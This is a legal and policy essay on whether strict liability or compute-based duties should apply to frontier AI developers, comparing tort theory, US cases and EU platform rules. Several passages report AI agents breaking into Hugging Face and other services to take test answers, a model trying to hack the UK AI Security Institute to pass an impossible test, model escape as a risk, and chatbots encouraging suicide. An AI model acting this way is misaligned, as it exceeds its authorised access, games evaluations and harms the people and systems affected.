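Fletcher's principle explains the law on aircraft and wild animals better than the law on cars. A careful driver endangers pedestrians far more than they endanger the driver, yet American courts generally require an injured pedestrian to prove negligence. Fletcher's account of driving compares motorists with one another, so it doesn't cover pedestrians. His principle may show that the law on pedestrians is unfair, but it doesn't describe that law. The result also depends on whom one compares, since the mill owner creates an unusual risk relative to a miner but not relative to other mill owners.

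### Taking the bad with the good

Fletcher's principle compares only risks, while Gregory Keating, an American tort scholar, gives more weight to benefits. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, he argues against leaving the study of liability for business accidents to economists, and in *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000) he asks how to divide the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. On this view, those who profit from an activity should also bear its accident costs.

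Suppose a quarry's blasting does $50,000 of damage to one family's house. If the family bears the loss, it is in effect subsidising the quarry. If the quarry pays and passes the cost on to 10,000 customers, the people who wanted the stone each pay $5, an amount they will hardly notice.

Keating's argument is a good reason to charge a business, although the business may mainly be a convenient way to collect money from everyone who benefits. It is a weaker reason to limit strict liability to abnormal dangers. A bakery profits from its delivery vans just as a quarry profits from dynamite, so the argument seems to make the bakery pay for accidents its drivers could not have avoided. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs another reason to treat dynamite differently.

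Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher at Oxford, offered a justification in his 1988 essay "Responsibility and Luck". He compared acting to placing a bet. People get credit and rewards when their choices turn out well, even if luck had a lot to do with it, so it is fair that they also answer for bad results, provided they have the ordinary abilities that let most people win more often than they lose. Honoré did not think this was enough to justify making them pay damages. The law needs something more, which may be fault or may be a special risk of harm in the activity, as there is in quarrying with dynamite but probably not in delivering bread.

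The betting comparison is harder to accept from the victim's side. The quarry chose to bet, but the family next door may not have known about it. That is a reason to make the quarry pay, but the quarry has still gambled with someone else's house, and paying for the damage afterwards may not put everything right. The comparison also works badly for people who rarely win, because a firm that has never made money from blasting has had little good luck to set against the bad.

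### The harm that care cannot remove

The economist Steven Shavell sees liability as a way to influence decisions. His paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A negligence rule can make a driver careful, but a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip.

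Suppose that a blast is worth 30 to the blaster and that proper care costs 10. Even with that care, the blast has a 4 percent chance of causing damage worth 1,000. Its expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage, is therefore 40.

| | Blaster under negligence | Blaster under strict liability | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the blast | 30 | 30 | 30 |
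| Cost of care | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected harm | 0 (the neighbours bear it) | −40 | −40 |
| Total | 20 | −20 | −20 |

Under negligence, the careful blaster gains 20 and goes ahead, although the blast leaves society as a whole 20 worse off. Under strict liability he would lose 20, so he would not go ahead. If the blast were worth 70 to him, he would go ahead under either rule, because even under strict liability he would have 20 left after paying for care and harm. Strict liability therefore works like a price, discouraging only blasts that are worth less than the combined cost of care and harm.

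A court could in theory reach the same result by finding the firm negligent for blasting when the benefit is only 30. Shavell thought courts rarely know enough to do this, since they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. Courts also miss many precautions. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a blasting firm that trains its staff badly because no court will find out. If the firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will train them properly whenever training costs less than the harm it prevents, and the court only has to work out what harm the firm caused and how large it was.

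Shavell's argument depends on who is better placed to reduce the danger. If pedestrians can always recover damages from careful drivers, they have less financial reason to cut back on walking. He proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the victim's losses gives both sides the right incentives. He expected strict liability to work best where the injurer does something distinctive and dangerous while the victim is just living a normal life. He also assumed that the blaster receives the full benefit of the blast. If the blast were worth another 30 to the town, strict liability would stop it even though its total benefit of 60 would exceed its total cost of 50.

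His argument also gives little support to the rule that strict liability applies only to uncommon activities. A blaster facing a bill of 40 makes the same calculation whether or not a hundred other firms are blasting. Shavell found no other country with this rule, and he noted that American courts have described storing petroleum, displaying fireworks and carrying hazardous substances as common. A single gas company's activity can count as common if its pipes run through the whole town. Fletcher's principle can explain part of the rule, because people who all do the same dangerous thing may endanger one another equally. But households do not endanger the gas company in return, so the principle doesn't justify protecting the company from strict liability.

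### Who caused the harm?

Blackburn gave a causal reason for the rule in *Rylands*, that there would have been no flood without the reservoir. But the water would have done no damage without the mine either. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) used this kind of point against the usual question of how to stop A from harming B. He described a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door, but stopping the machinery would have harmed the confectioner. Coase thought the problem was to avoid the more serious harm, and we cannot determine which harm is more serious just from knowing who made the noise.

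Coase also showed that liability may not affect what people do. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy another $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the $3. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, which he gives up if he refuses. Either way, keeping the steer costs him $3, so he makes the same decision, and the liability rule affects only which of them ends up richer.

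This assumes that bargaining is free. A rancher can talk to the farmer next door, but a blaster cannot negotiate with everyone who might walk past the site. Where bargaining fails, the rule does affect behaviour. Shavell also rejected the suggestion that harm is an ambiguous concept just because it takes two parties. It usually matters more to control the presence of the blaster than that of the passers-by. Coase's point therefore defeats the claim that causing harm is enough to make someone liable, but not arguments based on unequal risk, benefit or incentives.

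### When care is enough

Shavell's reasoning can also support negligence, as a chemical spill case shows. A railway tank car belonging to the manufacturer American Cyanamid leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, in a freight yard at Blue Island, near Chicago. Judge Moran, who first heard the case, put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and noted that about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. The railway that ran the yard sued American Cyanamid for the clean-up cost and won on the basis of strict liability.

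In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit reversed this ruling. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, traces the two judges' disagreement to how they interpreted and applied the section 520 factors. Posner thought the leak had come from carelessness with the tank car, not from any property of acrylonitrile that made leaks unavoidable. If care could have prevented the leak, the threat of a negligence claim should be enough to produce that care. He also considered the danger of shipping the chemical rather than the danger of the chemical itself. Sending such cargo around Chicago would have been impractical because the rail network ran through the city, and Posner even suggested, much as Coase might have, that it might be the houses near the yard that were in the wrong place.

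In the blasting example, suppose care costing 10 reduced the expected harm to 1 instead of 40. The blaster would gain 20 under negligence and 19 under strict liability, so it would go ahead under both. Strict liability would add little except more claims for courts to handle, so Posner's preference for negligence makes sense where care removes nearly all the danger.

Even when a careful person could have prevented a leak, a court may not discover who was careless. The accident may destroy evidence, and a railway's safety depends on thousands of small decisions about inspection and training. This is why Shavell includes the transport of hazardous materials by rail among the activities that negligence law controls poorly. Shavell has a better argument than Posner unless courts can observe the precautions that matter.

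### A charity's explosives

Suppose a charity uses explosives to cut a water channel for a poor village. It hires the best engineers, takes every known precaution and charges nothing. A stone flies further than anyone thought likely and wrecks a farmer's roof. Nobody has done anything wrong, so any reason for making the charity pay cannot depend on blame.

Fletcher's reason still applies, because the charity exposed the farmer to a risk that he did not impose on it in return. Honoré's does too, since the charity chose a specially dangerous method and would have taken the credit if the work had gone well. Shavell's applies if the prospect of paying would lead the charity to consider digging the channel by hand. Keating's gives a less obvious answer, because the villagers received the benefit, so perhaps they should pay, or the public should pay on their behalf. None of the four reasons depends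 on blame, although Fletcher and Honoré care whether the charity had a real choice. Fletcher would excuse the charity's engineer if someone had forced him at gunpoint to light the fuse.

Blame matters to the objection that innocent people should never have to pay. Posner prefers negligence, which also makes payment depend on fault, but he does so for a practical reason, because a negligence claim is usually enough to make people careful. Someone could agree with him without thinking that a careful blaster deserves to keep his money.

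Shavell's reason would hold even if the charity paid the price of the roof to the public treasury instead of the farmer, because the charity would have the same incentive to avoid unnecessary blasting. The case for giving the money to the farmer has to come from fairness, as Fletcher and Keating understand it. If the stone had landed in an empty field, the charity would have owed nothing under strict liability, whereas a duty to test an AI model applies even if the model never harms anyone.

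## Do large training runs count as abnormally dangerous?

A training run doesn't hurt anyone in the way that a blast does. Computers adjust a list of numbers, and if nobody ever used the resulting model, it would probably harm nobody. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that some risks arise during development, before release, because a thief could steal the model or the model could escape its developer's control. The reservoir in *Rylands* was similar, since it became dangerous only once the owners filled it. A court would probably have to treat training as the first part of a longer activity that includes storing, testing and releasing the model.

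### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues for making AI developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He relies on the two conditions in the Restatement (Third), that the activity is uncommon and that it carries a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the first, because so few organisations have the necessary computing power. He expects the second to be controversial but believes AI meets it too.

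Weil admits that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". Some critics took this to mean he thought AI was very unlikely to fit the legal definition, but Weil replied that they had misdescribed his view. He doubts that courts would reach his result by applying existing doctrine mechanically, but he thinks they should extend the doctrine because the reasons behind it apply to AI.

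Renee Henson, a legal scholar then at the University of Missouri, would apply strict liability more narrowly, only to some uses of AI and only for injury to people, land or personal property. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) applies the six factors of the Restatement (Second) to a widely used health-care tool that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured white patients over black ones. She concludes that the tool arguably counts as abnormally dangerous.

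Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, made the most recent argument on 29 July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that language models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Porcaro would let victims recover damages from both the company hosting a model and the person using it.

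Training compute matters only in Weil's argument, where it is evidence that the activity is uncommon. Henson's example is dangerous because of how hospitals use it. Porcaro's is dangerous because of what the models can do, which is partly a result of specific training in cybersecurity. Someone could accept all three arguments without thinking that using a particular number of operations in training makes a model dangerous.

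The main opponent is Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who proposed with Dean Ball that regulators should supervise AI companies according to their research spending. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, though he would change some of its rules. Victims also have other options, and RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer he wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers products liability and public nuisance as well as negligence.

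### Likelihood and gravity

The worst harms that people fear from AI would be grave enough to meet any version of the test. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to more deaths than any quarry blast. It is harder to establish how likely such harms are. Critics of Weil's proposal observe that explosives and wild animals had visibly injured people before courts imposed strict liability for them, and that experts and the public agree that both are dangerous. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and experts disagree about the chance of one.

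In a 2025 post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about the size of a risk, because what developers pay depends on the injuries that occur. That holds for damages, but the size of the risk still matters when deciding whether to apply strict liability. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that a judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A judge who could not tell whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a hundred or one in a million would have trouble calling the risk "highly significant". Legislators could settle the question by statute, but they would face the same disagreement.

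The type of harm matters too. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage. The Hugging Face intruders, by contrast, took answers to a test of hacking skills. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. If an attack shut down a hospital's equipment and patients died, the harm would be physical, but plaintiffs would still have to show that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

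### Whether care removes the danger

Porcaro calls the Hugging Face breach a "perfect example" of risk that nobody can fully remove. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also broken into several other public services. Porcaro cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

His own account points at least as much to carelessness, since he says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. An injured person would build a negligence claim on facts like weak safeguards and slow detection. A developer can run such tests on machines with no outside connection, although the tests may then be less realistic. If that would have prevented the breach, the breach resembles the tank car leak in Judge Posner's railway case more than harm from careful blasting.

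The breach would be better evidence for Porcaro's argument if it had happened despite the containment that experts recommended beforehand. He also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that a model had tried to break into the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible test. This suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models or tests, but it doesn't show that good containment fails.

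The argument about remaining risk becomes stronger once a developer releases a model, because the developer can no longer rely on keeping it isolated. Weil gives the example of a company that does all the standard testing, but whose model helps a criminal run an enormous internet scam after the criminal gets around the safeguards. He thinks the company would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

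He attributes this to the narrow question courts ask about care. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, they ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to examine an AI company's precautions in the same way, without asking whether it should have deployed the model at all. As Ramakrishnan reports, Weil argues in an unpublished paper of July 2026 that negligence fails most clearly when a model behaves in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, because there is then no precaution the developer should have taken.

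Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid likewise said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a company that argued its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company argued instead that it had tested the model thoroughly.

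Ramakrishnan has the better argument about reckless releases, but he doesn't fully answer Weil. A release can be reasonable because its benefits exceed its risks, and still hurt someone. Under negligence, the victim would bear that loss, as the careful blaster's neighbours would. In such cases, Weil and Ramakrishnan could agree that the developer made the right decision but disagree about who should pay for the harm.

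### Common usage, place and value

Weil's point that few organisations can train frontier models is strong today, but Ramakrishnan expects it to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, gain dangerous capabilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. The forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 also supports his view. But even if a few dozen companies train large models, they will still be far fewer than the people who drive.

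The result also depends on how a court describes the activity. Training above 10^26 operations is rare, but millions of people use the resulting models. American courts have sometimes called an activity common because it reaches many people, as with a town's gas supplier. By that reasoning, a developer could reduce its risk of strict liability by exposing more of the public to its model. This is a good reason to follow Henson, who would not have courts consider how common the activity is in AI cases. She would also drop the question of whether the activity suits its location, which made sense for blasting but matters little for software that people can use from anywhere.

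The last factor in the older test, value to the community, favours developers. Models help doctors diagnose patients and programmers fix code, so a court might hesitate to call training them abnormally dangerous. Usefulness is no longer a direct factor under the Restatement (Third), so an AI company would have a weaker defence in a state that follows the newer test.

### Users, sellers and criminals

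American courts have generally imposed strict liability on people who use highly dangerous things, rather than on those who sell them. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable, but Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger lies in how buyers misuse them. An AI company that runs agents in its own laboratory resembles the blasting company. One that publishes its model's weights is closer to a seller, since other people decide what to do with the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers for paying customers falls in between, because it operates the model but the customers give the instructions.

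A criminal's misuse doesn't always free the person who created the danger from liability. In the 1978 Alaska case on stored explosives, thieves blew up the storage site to hide their theft. The court still held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable, because such an act was foreseeable enough that the thieves' crime didn't relieve them of responsibility. The overflowing bathroom in *Rickards v Lothian* was different because it created no special danger. If a court accepted that keeping a model that could help build a biological weapon was abnormally dangerous, a developer who let a thief steal it would find it hard to distinguish the explosives case.

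Ramakrishnan's examples show why one rule cannot sensibly cover every kind of misuse. In one, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he learns to hack into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, someone spreads malicious software using a model that helps people send email more efficiently. It seems wrong to make the developers pay damages simply because they made good tools. Courts have similarly protected sellers of ordinary goods, ruling, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. In a third example, a university carelessly retrains a well-made model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may owe damages for a wrong diagnosis, but he sees no reason to hold the original developer liable unless it had grounds to expect the university's carelessness.

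Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to excuse developers from all responsibility for misuse, and Weil doesn't want to hold them liable for everything. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But he thinks a victim could not plausibly sue Meta if the open model instead helped Chinese companies catch up, and the competition led OpenAI to release a harmful model too hastily. Weil also thinks AI developers can block some misuse while allowing other uses, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

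That difference supports holding AI developers liable for failing to block what they could have blocked. It gives less reason to hold them liable when a determined criminal defeats the best available safeguards. Weil would let victims recover in that case too, if the activity was abnormally dangerous. If one company trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third sold it, a court would have to decide which of those steps was abnormally dangerous and apply negligence to the others. In many states, the victim could then recover the full amount from any company held liable, and that company would have to seek a share from the rest.

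### Benefits that developers cannot capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a company earns 1 cent by telling a user the safe dose of a common medicine, and other people gain $1 from the answer without paying for it. One answer in 50 million leads to a death valued at $10 million, so the expected harm per answer is 20 cents. On average, society gains 81 cents from each answer, but under strict liability the company loses 19 cents and has a financial reason to make its model refuse. Under negligence, answering would be reasonable and the company would owe nothing, assuming the court judged correctly.

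Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should reward benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting companies pass the cost of harm on to others. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. If users receive the benefit, the company can also charge them more.

But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy doesn't solve the problem in the example. A company that received $1 billion for AI research would still lose 19 cents by answering the next question about medicine. The government would have to pay for each useful kind of answer, and it doesn't know enough to do that. Weil can reply that a developer may find a safeguard that prevents the deaths without blocking the answers, and that strict liability gives it a reason to look for one. His rule would work well where such a safeguard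 exists, but Ramakrishnan's objection applies where the harmful and useful answers are hard to tell apart.

The argument counts against making developers pay for all the harm, but only on grounds of public benefit. Ramakrishnan says that he mostly leaves aside justice between the developer and the victim, in part because the law and ordinary moral thinking are divided about when people should pay for harm they cause without fault. He doesn't claim that a careful developer deserves to keep its money. A family that lost someone because of a useful answer could still ask why it should bear the loss when strangers received the benefits. If public benefit is the reason for denying the family damages, public compensation would be fairer than leaving it with nothing.

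Other critics of strict liability argue that it is unfair to make a developer pay for harm regardless of the precautions it took, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee what an AI model will do. They consider it especially unfair when society benefits from the developer's work. But the same could be said of blasting, where the danger that remains despite care is a reason for strict liability.

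These critics prefer a rule under which the developer pays unless it proves it was not at fault. Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for clear malfunctions. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone, and in a stronger version the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Both proposals help victims who cannot find out what happened inside an AI company, and a careful developer could still win. But the stronger version reverses the burden of proof, which was one of the complaints about SB 1047. The reversal is easier to accept here because it follows an injury and a plain failure of the model, which are much stronger evidence of carelessness than a training run above 10^26 operations.

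### When a company cannot pay

Strict liability puts a price on risk only if the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. His figures imply the following expected losses under strict liability, if the developer can lose no more than it owns.

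| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to the developer | Cost plus expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, because a careful company can escape liability. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would choose it, spending $50 million and owing nothing for a catastrophe, instead of facing a total of $60 million with the basic programme. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, a developer that cared only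 about money would still choose the basic one, since avoiding liability would cost $200 million. Negligence is better than strict liability in this example, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

Weil proposes awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 in harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If deploying the system had also created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Current law would make such awards difficult because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are wary of amounts many times larger than the actual harm. These awards would be 200 times larger. Weil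 accepts that the method fails if a catastrophe is likely to happen without enough smaller accidents first.

Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover itself. Henson also proposes compulsory insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That Act requires nuclear operators to insure themselves, contribute to a shared second layer of cover if an accident exhausts the first, and waive certain defences after a serious accident. In return, it limits their liability. Weil rejects such a limit for AI because he thinks nobody yet knows which rules would make AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the largest disasters. Henson is more concerned with compensating victims quickly while helping the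 industry grow.

### Lawsuits and bills

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, as both Weil and Ramakrishnan accept. Early lawsuits have mostly concerned chatbots, especially claims that they contributed to suicides. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle that case and four related ones. Such rulings can help decide whether companies owe chatbot users a duty, but they do not decide whether training a large model is abnormally dangerous.

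The bills Ramakrishnan lists are likewise mainly about what AI systems do to people. California's Assembly Bill 316, which is now law, stops defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. California also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and bills in Michigan and Florida proposed rights to sue on behalf of children. The AI-LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under principles taken from products liability. As Ramakrishnan describes them, none of these measures makes liability depend on training compute. SB 53 does apply above a compute threshold, but its findings use the language of negligence, referring to developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

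Legislatures could also use liability law to protect developers. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a discussion in which participants listed safe harbours among six possible tools. A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. Congress gave gun makers and dealers much broader protection in 2005, when it shielded them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

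A liability shield for developers above a compute threshold would answer some complaints about unequal treatment by giving the most heavily regulated companies something in return. But it would shift the unfairness onto victims, because someone injured through a large model would have a weaker claim than someone injured in the same way through a small one. A legislature could reduce the problem by limiting the shield to companies that passed an independent safety audit and by setting up a fund to compensate people who lost the right to sue.

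### Compared with a compute presumption

Strict liability and compute thresholds can both burden a careful developer, but they do so at different times and in different amounts.

| | Strict liability | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the burden | Actual harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | A large enough training run |
| What the other side must show | That the activity caused the harm | No harm or causation |
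| Usual burden | Damages, possibly more than the company owns | Testing, reporting and security; in Europe also risk mitigation |
| Developer of a harmless model | Owes nothing, though it may have to buy insurance | Must still comply |
| Careful developer of a harmful model | Must pay for the harm | Must comply, but owes no fine for the harm itself |

The complaint about blame without fault is more serious against strict liability, since a company could do everything right and still lose all it owns. The threshold costs a developer money even if its model never hurts anyone, so the complaint about judgment by category is more serious there. A developer could therefore accept that blasting companies should pay for the roofs they break, even when they were careful, and still object to being required to test a harmless model.

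Some reasons for strict liability also apply to compute duties more directly than others. Fletcher and Keating explain why an injurer should compensate a victim, but compute duties apply before anyone has been harmed. Shavell's concern with incentives is more relevant, because harm that liability fails to deter has to be prevented some other way. If a regulator could require the developer with $5 billion in assets to carry out the comprehensive programme before release, it would not have to rely on the company's ability to pay for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan gives a different reason for acting in advance. He thinks government institutions or independent experts should check companies' work before harm occurs, because fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for dangers and disclosing them.

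Compulsory insurance would bring the two systems closer together. In the earlier example, 10 of the 40 models above the threshold were dangerous, and each dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage unless someone caught it. An insurer that covered all 40 developers and couldn't tell their models apart would have to charge each one $250 million just to pay the claims. A test costs $5 million, so every developer with a harmless model would want it tested, and the insurer would probably insist on testing. Developers would then pay for the same tests that a compute duty requires, though an insurer could use a better indicator than compute to choose which models to test.

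### Could scale mark who is strictly liable?

A statute could make developers strictly liable only for models trained above a certain amount of compute. Compute is a crude sign of danger, but this rule would in one respect be fairer to developers than using the same threshold to require testing, because they would owe damages only if their models caused the relevant harm. The developers of the 30 harmless models above the threshold would owe none, although they might have to buy insurance.

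The threshold would be harder to justify to victims. Suppose two criminal groups each attack a hospital with the same kind of malicious software. One group uses a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the other uses a model trained with 9 × 10^25, and both developers took reasonable care. Only the first hospital could recover its losses, although the attacks were equally bad and the second model may have been just as capable. Developers could also avoid the threshold by selling only small models distilled from larger ones, unless the law covered both.

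Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would fit the harm better, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous. Models that find flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple programs, are harder to classify. He thinks judges would have to decide by comparing risks and benefits, as they already do in negligence cases. A compute threshold is clear, but it doesn't separate these abilities either.

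A legislature could combine the two conditions, imposing strict liability only when a model above the threshold caused harm such as mass casualties or physical damage from a cyberattack. Developers of large models would then not be strictly liable for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Covered companies would also know in advance that they needed insurance. The second hospital would still have a grievance, and the best remedy would be to let it recover without proving fault if it could show that the smaller model had the same dangerous capability.

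## How does other law justify duties based on size?

Like AI developers, some other companies have duties that depend on size and apply before anyone has been hurt. The European Union places extra duties on online platforms with many users, the United States does so for banks with large balance sheets, and both regulate sites that store large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Companies in these fields have made several of the same complaints about fairness. Judges and legislators have answered some of them, but their answers may not work for thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

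### Online platforms: 45 million users

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to "very large online platforms". These have an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of the population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). The European Commission must designate any platform that reaches this figure, even if the platform shows that its service is harmless.

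The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), in a case brought by Amazon, lists the duties of a platform designated as very large under the Digital Services Act. The platform must assess the systemic risks that arise from its service, including the spread of illegal content and foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It may have to change its design, terms or advertising to reduce those risks. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling users, publish an archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to some of its data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. The Act's preamble says large platforms are singled out because of their reach, since the same problem affects more people on a platform that a tenth of the EU's population uses.

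Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, was the first company to challenge its designation. It sells both its own goods and those of outside merchants, but only the merchants' part counts as a platform under the DSA. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that Zalando had 83 million monthly users but attributed only about 31 million of them to the merchants, based on the value of the merchants' sales. The General Court rejected that estimate in September 2025. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, people can see a merchant's listing without buying anything, and Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen such listings from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed to them.

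Zalando also denied that user numbers show danger. On its website, it contrasted its record with those of other designated platforms, which had removed thousands or even millions of pieces of content. The judges replied that a marketplace can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products, so the number of users was not a "manifestly inappropriate" criterion.

Zalando's complaint about equal treatment was partly about how platforms' users are counted. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, said that the Commission had judged Zalando by its visitors and other companies by their users. The DSA prescribes no counting method, and the Commission has not used its power to adopt one, but the General Court found the rules clear enough. It suggested that if other platforms were counting badly, that would be a failure to comply rather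 than a defect in the law.

A later case shows how much a user count can depend on the method. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), the company behind Stripchat, an adult video site, reported about 31 million users after deducting 49 percent for people who had left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the company's figure for unique visitors already excluded most of these people, and counted about 62 million. The General Court held that the Commission could reject the deduction if it gave sufficient reasons. Compute is easier to count than users, because a platform has to infer its number of users from imperfect records of who visited.

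### Amazon's case against the line

Amazon argued that the 45-million-user threshold violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to equal treatment. It did not dispute that its European store had more users than that. The General Court rejected the whole challenge on 19 November 2025.

The judges agreed with Amazon that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, since they may be expensive and require a company to reorganise. But the EU may limit that freedom if it has a good enough reason and the limit is proportionate. Amazon said there was no such reason in its case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025), the company said that its store "only sells goods" and does not spread or amplify opinions.

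The EU General Court (2025) treated Amazon's own precautions as evidence of risk. Amazon's advertising rules prohibited political campaigning, deceptive claims and pictures of children in dangerous situations. The judges reasoned that customers and advertisers could use the store to spread such material, because otherwise Amazon would not have needed to forbid it. The inference is fair, but a rule against something shows only that it could happen, not that it happens often. AI developers can expect the same reasoning, because a company that trains its model to refuse questions about biological weapons has acknowledged that users might ask them.

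Amazon also claimed that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones have reputations to protect. Even if that is true, a large marketplace may expose more people to them. For example, if a careless marketplace with 2 million users showed a dangerous product to 1 in 1,000 of them each month, it would expose 2,000 people. A careful one with 50 million users would expose 5,000, even if it showed such a product to only 1 in 10,000.

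If the careful marketplace improved tenfold, however, it would expose only 500, so a company's conduct can matter more than its size. The General Court answered that a platform whose checks worked in the past could still fail while it has 45 million users. That is a good reason to keep watching a careful company, but a weaker reason to make it do as much as a careless one. The DSA accounts for this difference mainly through the duty to mitigate, under which a platform that has found fewer risks has less to do.

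The EU principle of equal treatment requires the legislature to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless it has an objective justification for doing otherwise. Amazon argued that it should not have the same duties as social networks because they pose different dangers. The judges replied that marketplaces also pose several of the risks that the DSA lists. They also did not accept that Amazon was comparable to an online retailer that sells only its own stock. Such a retailer knows what it is selling, but several million outside sellers use Amazon's store, and the DSA exempts platforms from liability for illegal content that they do not know about. A large platform can therefore help to spread illegal content without knowing it and without being liable for it.

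That exemption strengthens the case for duties on platforms, because the duties partly replace the missing liability. The compute laws give AI developers no comparable exemption, so this part of the reasoning does not apply to them.

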